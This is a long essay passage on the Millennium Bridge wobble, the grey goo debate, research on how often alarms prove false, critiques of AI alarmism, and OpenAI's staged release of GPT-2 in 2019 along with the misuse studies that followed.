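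The damping of the empty span is about 11,000 newton-seconds per metre. Each walker removes 150, so the calculated critical number is about 73 walkers. The test crowd reached 166, so the calculation was too low by more than a factor of two, though for a designer this error is on the safe side.

The inputs may be part of the trouble. Low and Burnton proposed 300 as a single value of *k* for all frequencies up to 1.3 hertz, pending further tests. A value of 132 would have given 166 walkers. A bridge's damping is also hard to determine. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, used a damping figure almost three times as high, which gives 195 walkers. The swaying also did not always start as soon as the crowd passed the limit. Low and Burnton thought it might need a trigger, such as a gust of wind, and advised designers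 to assume that one would always occur.

### A smooth cause and a sharp effect

If the critical number of walkers on the north span was 166, each walker removed 1/166 of the span's original damping. In Newland's analysis, net damping falls in a straight line as the crowd grows, even as it passes through zero.

When the bridge is empty, a small sway of the deck halves in about 14 seconds. With 83 walkers this takes twice as long, and with 150 it takes about two and a half minutes, but the sway still dies out. With 182 walkers the sway doubles every two and a half minutes, and with 332 it doubles every 14 seconds. With a full load of 700 it would double every four or five seconds, until people could no longer walk normally. The damping differs very little between 150 and 182 walkers, which are 16 below and 16 above the critical number, but that small difference determines whether the sway dies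 out or grows until it throws people off balance.

Keeping the initial movement small does not help. As Low and Burnton explained, doubling the sway quadruples both the energy that walkers put in and the energy that damping takes out. Which is larger depends only on the size of the crowd.

The sudden swaying could have been predicted, but only by someone who knew to measure the damping. The deck's movement alone would have given little warning at 150 walkers. Timing how long a small sway took to die away would have shown the damping shrinking steadily as the number of walkers grew, making it possible to estimate the number at which it would reach zero.

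Whether the change was strictly discontinuous depends on what eventually limits the motion. In Arup's description, once the sway starts to grow, it keeps growing until people have difficulty walking, so its final size jumps at the critical number of pedestrians. In the model of Strogatz and colleagues, the final size rises continuously from zero, though very steeply at first. Pedestrians would hardly notice the difference, and in either case the sharp effect was real and did not depend on how it was measured. Researchers dispute whether the same is true of sudden gains in language models.

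The Arup engineers concluded in Ingenia that a bridge may behave well under smaller crowds and still fail under a crowd of critical size. Years of safe use are weak evidence of safety if the crowds were always below that size.

### The earlier bridges

Other bridges had already passed that threshold. In 1972 a German report described a new footbridge that swayed strongly while 300 to 400 people crossed it. Hugo Bachmann and Walter Ammann retold the case in a 1987 book on vibrations caused by people, and supposed that the walkers had fallen into step with the bridge. In 1975 someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge in New Zealand, a large, conventional road bridge, swaying as a crowd of demonstrators walked over it. In 1993 Yozo Fujino and colleagues published a study of the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, a 179-metre footbridge that moved more than a centimetre with up to 2,000 people on it.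 British bridges had the same problem at a rowing regatta in Chester in 1977 and at Birmingham's exhibition centre in 1990. Belykh and colleagues eventually listed about 30 such bridges.

The Arup engineers wrote that such cases "have not been widely published", and that practising bridge engineers therefore did not know of them. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Newland, who did not work for Arup, also described the phenomenon as not well known at the time. Low and Burnton recalled that the publicity in 2000 "jogged memories", and that information about several earlier events came out only then.

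Even a designer who had found the reports would have had trouble using them. None gave the force a walker exerts on a moving deck, so the designer could not have calculated how much damping a new bridge needed. The relevant design codes did not cover the effect either. Engineers also had a plausible reason not to investigate. On firm ground a walker's sideways force is about a tenth of the vertical force, and they expected the sideways forces of people walking out of step to cancel.

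Nobody seems to have given a warning about the Millennium Bridge, so there was none to dismiss. People who had seen the effect reported it on particular bridges, but no one had turned their reports into a check that every designer would have to make.

### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

Arup's formula gives the number of walkers needed but does not depend on why their forces follow the deck. The usual explanation was that people fell into step with the deck's movement. Within three months of the opening, Allan McRobie, a Cambridge engineer, attributed the wobble to "an unusual effect of synchronised walking" in *Millennial wobbles* (McRobie, 2000). Five years later, Strogatz and colleagues, including McRobie, developed the idea into a mathematical model borrowed from work on fireflies and other biological oscillators that fall into rhythm.

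In their model each walker pushes the deck left and right, and the deck's motion in turn shifts the timing of each walker's steps. People whose natural pace is close to the bridge's frequency lock on to it and drive it harder, which draws in others. Below the critical crowd the steps stay random. Above it, swaying and synchrony grow together, each feeding the other. The critical number is

*N* = (4*ζ*/π) × *K* / (*GCP*)

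where *ζ* is the damping (Low and Burnton's *c*), *K* the bridge's stiffness, *G* the greatest sideways force of one walker, *C* the sensitivity of people's steps to the motion, and *P* the concentration of walkers whose natural pace matches the bridge. The team had no direct measurement of *C*, so they chose a value that reproduced the north-span test. The model's agreement with the number of walkers in that test is therefore no evidence for it. With *C* fixed, the model also implied a typical sway of about 2 centimetres, which is what the test had reached when it stopped. That is better evidence, though the sway was still growing.

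The physicist Brian Josephson had offered a different explanation four days after the bridge opened. He wrote that the problem had "little to do with crowds walking in step" and came from people trying to keep their balance, as when several people stand up at once in a small boat. Belykh and colleagues, including McRobie, reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

This could happen with two people on the deck, one standing on the left foot and the other on the right. Each person's leg slants outwards and pushes the deck slightly outwards. When the deck is still, the two pushes cancel. If the deck moves left, it carries both feet with it. The first person's leg then slants more and pushes harder to the left, while the second person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the right. The combined force is now to the left, the direction the deck is already moving, even though neither person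 has changed the timing of their steps.

The team simulated three kinds of walker. One kind kept a fixed rhythm and could not synchronise, but the bridge still became unstable when its net damping reached zero. Another kind synchronised readily, but only after the swaying had begun. The simulations show that a bridge can in principle become unstable without synchrony, but they do not settle what happened in London, especially as the result depends on how people keep their balance. Walkers take energy out of the bridge if they place their feet according to their speed relative to the deck, but put energy in if they go by their speed relative to the fixed surroundings. The team found limited experimental support for the second rule.

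Both theories can match the size of the critical crowd, so that match cannot decide between them. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* also reported close agreement between full-scale tests on the bridge and a theory based on synchrony. Frequency is more informative. People walking normally sway from side to side about once a second, so if they have to fall into step with a bridge to make it sway, one with a much lower frequency should be nearly safe. But the Millennium Bridge's central span swayed at 0.49 hertz, more than five standard deviations below the average walking frequency that Strogatz and colleagues assumed. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded a crowd exciting two sideways motions at once, neither at the average walking frequency.

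On the present evidence, including direct observation of footsteps, walking in step with the bridge is more likely a consequence of the instability than its cause. Video from Toda Park suggested that at most a fifth of the crowd was in step with the bridge. Footage of the Millennium Bridge appears to show people rocking together, but Belykh and colleagues pointed out that it shows heads and upper bodies, which would sway with the deck anyway, and does not establish that feet landed together. *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016) noted that pedestrians there repeatedly fell in and out of phase with the deck. Sensors worn by walkers on another Japanese bridge showed that some synchrony does occur, and it can make the swaying worse.

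*A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* still gives the older explanation, that the London bridge swayed because people fell into step. A designer who believes that synchrony is essential to such swaying may think it is enough to keep a bridge's frequency away from normal walking pace. The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* called that approach "potentially dangerous".

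### The cure and the design rules

Arup could have stiffened the bridge so that its natural sway was too fast for walkers to excite. For the central span, this would have required raising the frequency about threefold, and so the stiffness at least ninefold, with a great deal of extra structure. Arup added damping instead. It installed 37 viscous dampers, which work like car shock absorbers, mostly under the deck. It also fitted more than 50 tuned-mass dampers, which are weights of one to three tonnes on springs that absorb energy by moving against the bridge. Most of these guard against vertical vibration, which Arup had not observed but other researchers thought possible.

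The original damping was typically 1% of critical damping or less, and Arup aimed for 15% to 20% in the sideways motions that mattered. The critical number of walkers is proportional to damping, so raising damping from 0.75% to 15% multiplies it by 20. On the north span, which has room for about 700 people, the new critical number would be more than 3,000 if the old one was 166, or nearly 1,500 if it was 73. Two thousand people walked over the whole bridge at three different speeds on 30 January 2002, and the movement was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit.

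Arup's engineers wanted checking for the effect to become a standard part of design, and Low and Burnton described how to do it. The designer picks the densest crowd the bridge should carry, applies the formula, and adds damping, mass or stiffness if the limit is too low. They urged designers to involve the client in choosing the crowd, because designing for a denser one can cost a lot of money.

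Official rules have followed unevenly. Czaplewski and Bocian (2025), in *Structural lateral dynamic stability requirements due to pedestrian loading*, regard Britain's supplement to the European design codes as arguably the most advanced guidance. It does not treat synchrony as necessary, but its final values rest on limited measurements from the Millennium Bridge alone. Many other countries that use the European codes have no national rules on the subject. The next version of those codes seems likely to recommend older methods that assume people fall into step, although only as optional guidance. (Mateusz Bocian is also a co-author of the 2021 paper, so this is not an independent verdict on the theory.)

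The problem has since recurred. Squibb Park Bridge in New York, which opened in 2013, bounced and swayed enough to need repairs. Its owner recovered $1.95 million in a settlement after an attempt to fix the bridge failed. The bridge was demolished in 2019. In Auckland, marchers made the harbour bridge sway in 2004 and 2022, as demonstrators had in 1975.

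## Self-replicating nanomachines, and how often alarms prove false

In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that machines too small to see might one day copy themselves out of control and destroy all other life. Forty years later, nobody has built such a machine. Drexler was describing a technology that did not exist, whereas Nagle had watched congestion choke a working network and someone had filmed a crowd making a bridge sway. Researchers have since tried to find out how often alarms prove false, and their answers depend heavily on which alarms they counted.

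### Grey goo

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* popularized the word "nanotechnology". It described "assemblers", tiny devices that could make almost anything cheaply, including more assemblers, by putting molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. Drexler calculated that if an assembler took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours. With unlimited raw material, they would outweigh the Earth within two days, though in practice the material would run out long before then. He feared that artificial "bacteria" of this kind, tougher than real ones, could reduce living things to dust within days. This became known as the grey goo problem.

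Such growth is regular but would look sudden. If replicators needed 60 doublings to cover a region, they would cover less than a thousandth of it after 50. At Drexler's speed, the last ten doublings would take less than three hours.

The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had helped write Berkeley Unix, the system that Nagle later urged people to repair. He knew that runaway copying could bring down a network, and thought it could do far worse in nanotechnology, robotics or genetic engineering. He judged the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely" within 20 years. He wrote that wild self-replication "could come suddenly" because, unlike the atomic bomb, it might not require a large and hard last step. He wanted people to give up research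 that was too dangerous, a policy he called relinquishment.

Joy's evidence was thin. After talking to physicists, he had believed for about ten years that nanotechnology might never work or was at least a long way off. He changed his mind in 1999, when a physicist told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Molecular machinery can copy itself, as bacteria do, but Joy did not show how anyone would get from a molecular circuit to an assembler.

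### Could an assembler work?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought that assemblers were impossible. He explained why in a September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, and Hal Finney (2001) posted long extracts from it to a mailing list. An atom forming a bond is affected by all the atoms around it, so Smalley argued that an assembler would have to control every one of them, with a separate arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would not fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a millionth of a millimetre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would tend to bond to the arm moving it and the arm often could not let go.

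Drexler replied in an open letter, and the two men debated the matter in a chemistry magazine. Baum (2003) introduced their exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and their atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without fingers.

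Smalley accepted Drexler's comparison with enzymes, but said that the known enzymes work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that controlling the positions of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions, and referred to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a few reactions would work reliably.

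The question about chemistry, unlike the argument about fingers, applied to what Drexler had proposed. He could answer it only with calculations, because nobody had built even a simple assembler.

Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, took the danger more seriously but questioned whether it could arrive unnoticed. He described his *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* as a first attempt to analyse the scenario quantitatively. Replicators would give off heat, and Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to consume the living world. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. His argument depends on someone watching for the heat and being able to respond, but unlike most other replies, it directly addresses the claim of suddenness.

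### Objections to the people

Many critics attacked the people giving the warnings. *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, an earlier Los Angeles Times interview, quoted a scientist who called assembler researchers "a fan club" who were "obsessed with this idea". The scientist was presumably Smalley, since he used the same phrases about fat and sticky fingers. Joy had quoted a passage about machines taking control and then revealed that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on this quotation, although Joy's main concern was self-replication.

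Smalley ended the 2003 exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 essays by school students near Houston. Nearly half the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. According to Baum, Smalley also believed that talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler suggested that Smalley wanted to protect research funding.

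Neither accusation helps to decide whether an assembler can work. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology, and Drexler had co-founded an institute to prepare society for the future he predicted, so both had something to lose. However, the essays are evidence that a warning can do harm whether or not it is true.

Others objected mainly to Joy's remedy of relinquishment. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, argued that the technologies were inevitable. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wanted ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy over dinner that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but he was talking about humans merging with robots, not grey goo.

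### The official verdict and the revised warning

Self-replicating nanomachines made headlines in Britain in 2003, after remarks by Prince Charles. A member of the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World that newspapers had warned of robots turning the planet into grey goo. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at the group's workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible.

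The group's final report appeared in July 2004. One member dismissed grey goo as "science fiction", according to Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*, and the group was just as sceptical of the hope that nanotechnology would eliminate cancer. But it warned that very small particles, which companies could already make, might harm people or the environment in ways that nobody had studied. The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reported that the group wanted the law to treat these particles as new chemicals, so that they would have to pass rigorous safety tests.

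Drexler had changed his own warning a month earlier. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that a desktop factory with tiny machines fixed inside it would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" and said that researchers had begun to abandon small self-replicating systems more than ten years before. The public had continued to worry about such systems during that time.

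Drexler still held, against Smalley, that the laws of physics allow runaway replication. He also still thought advanced nanotechnology was dangerous, but now believed the chief danger was deliberate misuse. He explained that he had described the worst case in 1986 because he feared readers would be so taken with the benefits that they ignored the risks. He still thought leaving the risks out would have been irresponsible, but he wished he had given runaway replication a less catchy name.

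Joy's 20-year forecast expired in 2020 without anyone having built an assembler. Whether grey goo was strictly a false alarm depends on whether Drexler or Smalley was right about the physics, which nobody has settled. People certainly did not prevent grey goo by heeding the warning. Governments kept funding nanotechnology, and no one came close enough to building a replicator to have to stop.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

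The best-known attempt to count false alarms concerns health and the environment. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published it in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner retold it for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The researchers found 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government regulated a risk that was minor or did not exist. They checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring those of international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

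Four cases met the paper's two conditions for a false alarm: a government had acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
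| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the artificial sweetener saccharin, irradiated food, and a plant disease called Southern corn leaf blight.

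The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be reasonable. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an army base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919. One of them died. Scientists knew of no new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic, and the government's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

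The flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. Counting only the money, and assuming vaccination would prevent the whole loss, $135 million was worth spending if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 2%. A government that rightly acts at odds like that will usually turn out to have responded to a false alarm. It is fairer to criticise Ford's advisers for how they decided. One of them suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

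Hansen and Tickner concluded that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but their count does not support so strong a claim. They took their cases from people complaining about regulation, and four authors or pairs of authors supplied most of the list. The count shows that many of those complaints were wrong or premature. It does not measure the share of all warnings that are false, because it leaves out warnings that everybody accepts were right and alarms that faded before anyone acted on them.

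The requirement that a government acted also excludes some obvious candidates. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the scare reduced vaccination in Britain, but regulators never restricted the vaccine, so the case does not count. Grey goo would have been excluded for the same reason. Disputed cases do not count as false alarms either. If all the undecided and unregulated cases proved groundless, 47 of the 88 would be false alarms instead of four.

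Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also challenged the cases classified as "real". He objected that Hansen and colleagues sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. These criteria could label a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner conceded that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but were confident that few genuine false alarms would be found.

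### Warnings that people ignored

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, a former diplomat, looked for common features in disasters that an expert had predicted in vain, such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. The person warning was usually a recognised expert who relied on data, felt personally responsible for being heard, and was sometimes hard to get along with. Often the disaster had never happened before, or no particular official had the job of preventing it. Clarke and Eddy then used these features to judge people who were warning of future dangers. One chapter considers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI more intelligent than humans could wipe them out.

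Nagle fits the pattern well, because he was an expert who had measurements and his colleagues were busy with other emergencies. But Drexler fits much of it too. He had technical expertise, he was describing something that had never happened, and his critics had a professional stake in the matter.

Clarke and Eddy chose warnings that had come true, so they could not find out how common the same features are among wrong warnings. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 warnings are right, and that 80% of the right ones have the features. If 20% of the wrong ones also have them, then 40 right warnings and 190 wrong ones have the features, and a warning with them has a 17% chance of being right, compared with 5% for warnings in general. If 80% of the wrong ones have them, the features do not help distinguish right warnings from wrong ones. The book gives some idea of how common the features are among right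 warnings, but not among wrong ones. Its list is still useful for explaining why officials ignore right warnings, which does not require a comparison with wrong ones.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A better study would list warnings as people issue them and follow up on all of them. The US National Weather Service does roughly this with its tornado warnings. It records whether a tornado followed each warning, and in about three-quarters of cases none did.

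In "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used these records to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as storm strength, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did, but the natural explanation is that people who have heard too many false alarms stop taking shelter.

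Studies of behaviour often find a weaker effect or none. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in "Crying Wolf" (1998), surveyed people on the Carolina coast who had faced two hurricanes in one summer, and found that an apparent false alarm in the first had little influence on whether they left for the second. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States about tornadoes. Respondents had little idea how often warnings in their own county were false, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter. These results do not refute Simmons and Sutter, since people may not act as they say they would in a survey, but they make it unsafe to assume that every false alarm reduces public trust.

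In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of frost did. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of frost loses less credibility when none comes, because the forecast allowed for that outcome.

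All this research concerns familiar dangers and repeated warnings from the same source. Warnings about new technology are rarer and come from many people, so one person's mistake may be held against another. For example, critics of recent AI warnings bring up OpenAI's caution in 2019 about its language model GPT-2.

### The case for discounting alarms

The political scientist John Mueller made the general argument on 18 September 2026, when other critics were also accusing people who warned about AI of alarmism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) recalled that a British prime minister said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. People feared chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most prominent scholars of international relations,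 declared a nuclear third world war unavoidable. When the Cold War ended peacefully, people began to fear Japan, China and terrorism instead, and then AI.

Others have made similar lists. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds toxic pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources.

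People can use Mueller's argument without understanding AI. Eminent and well-informed people have predicted the end of civilisation for a century, often with great confidence, and have been wrong every time. They could see how a danger might grow but did not foresee how people would respond to it. Someone who cannot judge the technical details of a new warning therefore has good reason to start with a low probability and to ask for better evidence than the fact that eminent people are worried.

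Mueller also complains that today's alarmists have learned to protect themselves from being proved wrong. Morgenthau's certainty made him look foolish as the years went by, but someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim, if nothing happens, to have been 90% right. This is a fair complaint about any single forecast, but a series of forecasts can be tested. If ten independent warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance of disaster, there would still be a 35% chance that none came true, and it would take 29 such warnings to bring this below 5%. A dozen failed warnings therefore count heavily against people who were certain, like Morgenthau, but much less against people who gave a chance of one in ten.

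Mueller's list is also as selective as Clarke and Eddy's, since it contains only failures. This is unavoidable for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The list also covers only claims that civilisation will end. Asbestos did not threaten civilisation, but it caused hundreds of thousands of deaths after people ignored early warnings, as edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported. A warning that an AI model may soon be able to break into computer networks is more like the asbestos warnings, so Mueller's list of failed apocalypses is a poor guide to it.

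The usual reply to Mueller is that a harm people have averted looks just like a false alarm. Acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer, both on Hansen and Tickner's list, are good examples. A 1994 book dismissed both as exaggerated, but a US government assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had already damaged sensitive mountain forests, and that the damage might spread if pollution was not reduced. The worst did not happen, but countries had cut the pollution that caused acid rain and phased out the chemicals that were destroying ozone.

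Anyone whose prediction has failed can claim that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs evidence. People must have acted differently because of the warning, and there must be reason to think the harm would otherwise have occurred. The ozone warning meets this standard because scientists had measured both the loss of ozone and the chemical reactions responsible. The swine flu warning does not, since most Americans were never vaccinated and the virus did not return anywhere, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody.

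Nuclear war is much harder to judge. Governments negotiated treaties and installed safeguards partly because people were afraid, but no one can say how likely a war would have been without those measures. Mueller himself approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial which argued that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is why the nuclear predictions failed, the people who made those predictions may deserve some of the credit.

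## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared people would misuse it. It released that version nine months later, after finding almost no misuse. Critics of later AI warnings often cite the episode as a case of crying wolf. Unlike Drexler's assemblers, GPT-2 existed, so other researchers could test OpenAI's concerns.

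### What GPT-2 could do

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they gave it some pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, followed by a sentence with no translation.

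They had suspected that this might work, because web pages contain examples of many tasks. One page in the training data quoted someone who hated the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". A model that has picked up a little French can predict that last word better. The translation results still surprised them, because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages. They found only about 10 megabytes of French in the data, roughly 500 times less than other researchers used for systems that learn to translate without paired examples.

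The scores were mostly poor, even for 2019. All scores in the table except the last row's measure overlap with human answers, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | Humans: 89 |
| French to English | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired examples: 33.5 |
| English to French | 5 | Replacing each word using a bilingual word list: slightly better |
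| Summarising news | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
| Factual questions, exact match | 4.1% | Systems that look up the answer: 30–50% |

Radford and colleagues wrote that this performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. They were interested that the model could do these things at all.

The kinds of abilities GPT-2 showed were unexpected, but there is little sign that they appeared suddenly as the models grew. Radford and colleagues trained models of four sizes, which scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest, on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Improvement on factual questions looked more abrupt. The smallest model did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question, while the largest got about five times as many right as the smallest. But that test counted only exact matches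 as correct, which can hide gradual improvement.

The model's writing made a much bigger impression than its scores. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier dialogue system's output for a single plausible sentence in late 2016. The intern was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's news story about English-speaking unicorns. OpenAI had hand-picked the samples it published. It said the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

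### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the model. The applications it listed were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI worried that such text would become cheap to produce in bulk. It did not warn that GPT-2 might suddenly gain new abilities.

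When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it released only a small version and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. People often say that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts those words in quotation marks, but they are not in the announcement. Melanie Mitchell, one of the Santa Fe researchers who object to loose talk of emergence, called a headline that used the phrase "overwrought".

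The paraphrase has some basis, since OpenAI did withhold the model because it might be dangerous. But it presents an uncertain and temporary decision as a confident prediction, which the later release appears to refute.

### The releases and the follow-up studies

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers. The credibility scores in the table come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain.

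| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

For the survey, the models continued the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a North Korean ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. Two hundred people rated each model's output for believability, accuracy and clarity. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that many readers noticed errors and explained them away, though one objected that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written it.

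In an earlier study by Kreps and McCain, a person chose the better GPT-2 samples. In one group, 72% of readers judged these samples credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

The difference between the two largest models in the survey was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave the small increase as a reason to release the largest. This reasoning is sensible if the only question is how much harm the next model adds, but a developer who compares each model only with the one before could justify a long series of small increases without asking whether the total was acceptable.

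OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but at that rate most flags can be wrong when machine-written text is rare. If a website screened a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more, at which about nine out of ten flags in this example would be right.

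Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda. They trained it further on four kinds of extremist writing, and the propaganda it produced was mostly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

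OpenAI also monitored online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They attributed the talk to media coverage, so the warning may have given some people the idea. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe. OpenAI was checking its own warning, but because it had been accused of exaggerating, it had no obvious reason to hide any misuse it found.

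### How people replied

Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that the immediate reaction from most academics who studied language processing was critical. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to generate hype. Howard agreed that it contained no real algorithmic advance but thought they had missed the point, because showing that something can be done is often the hardest step.

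The digital-rights group EFF made a more concrete complaint, that OpenAI had given a few journalists access to the full model before publishing the research. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. The early access is evidence that OpenAI wanted attention, but an organisation that sincerely wanted to make the public more sceptical of online text would have wanted attention too. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute adopted a staged release for a similar model, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

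Other critics said secrecy harmed research. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* describes openly sharing models as routine and expected in the field, which helps explain the anger. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, said the decision put academics "at a big disadvantage", according to an article from The Verge reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019). On Twitter she called it "Malicious BS".

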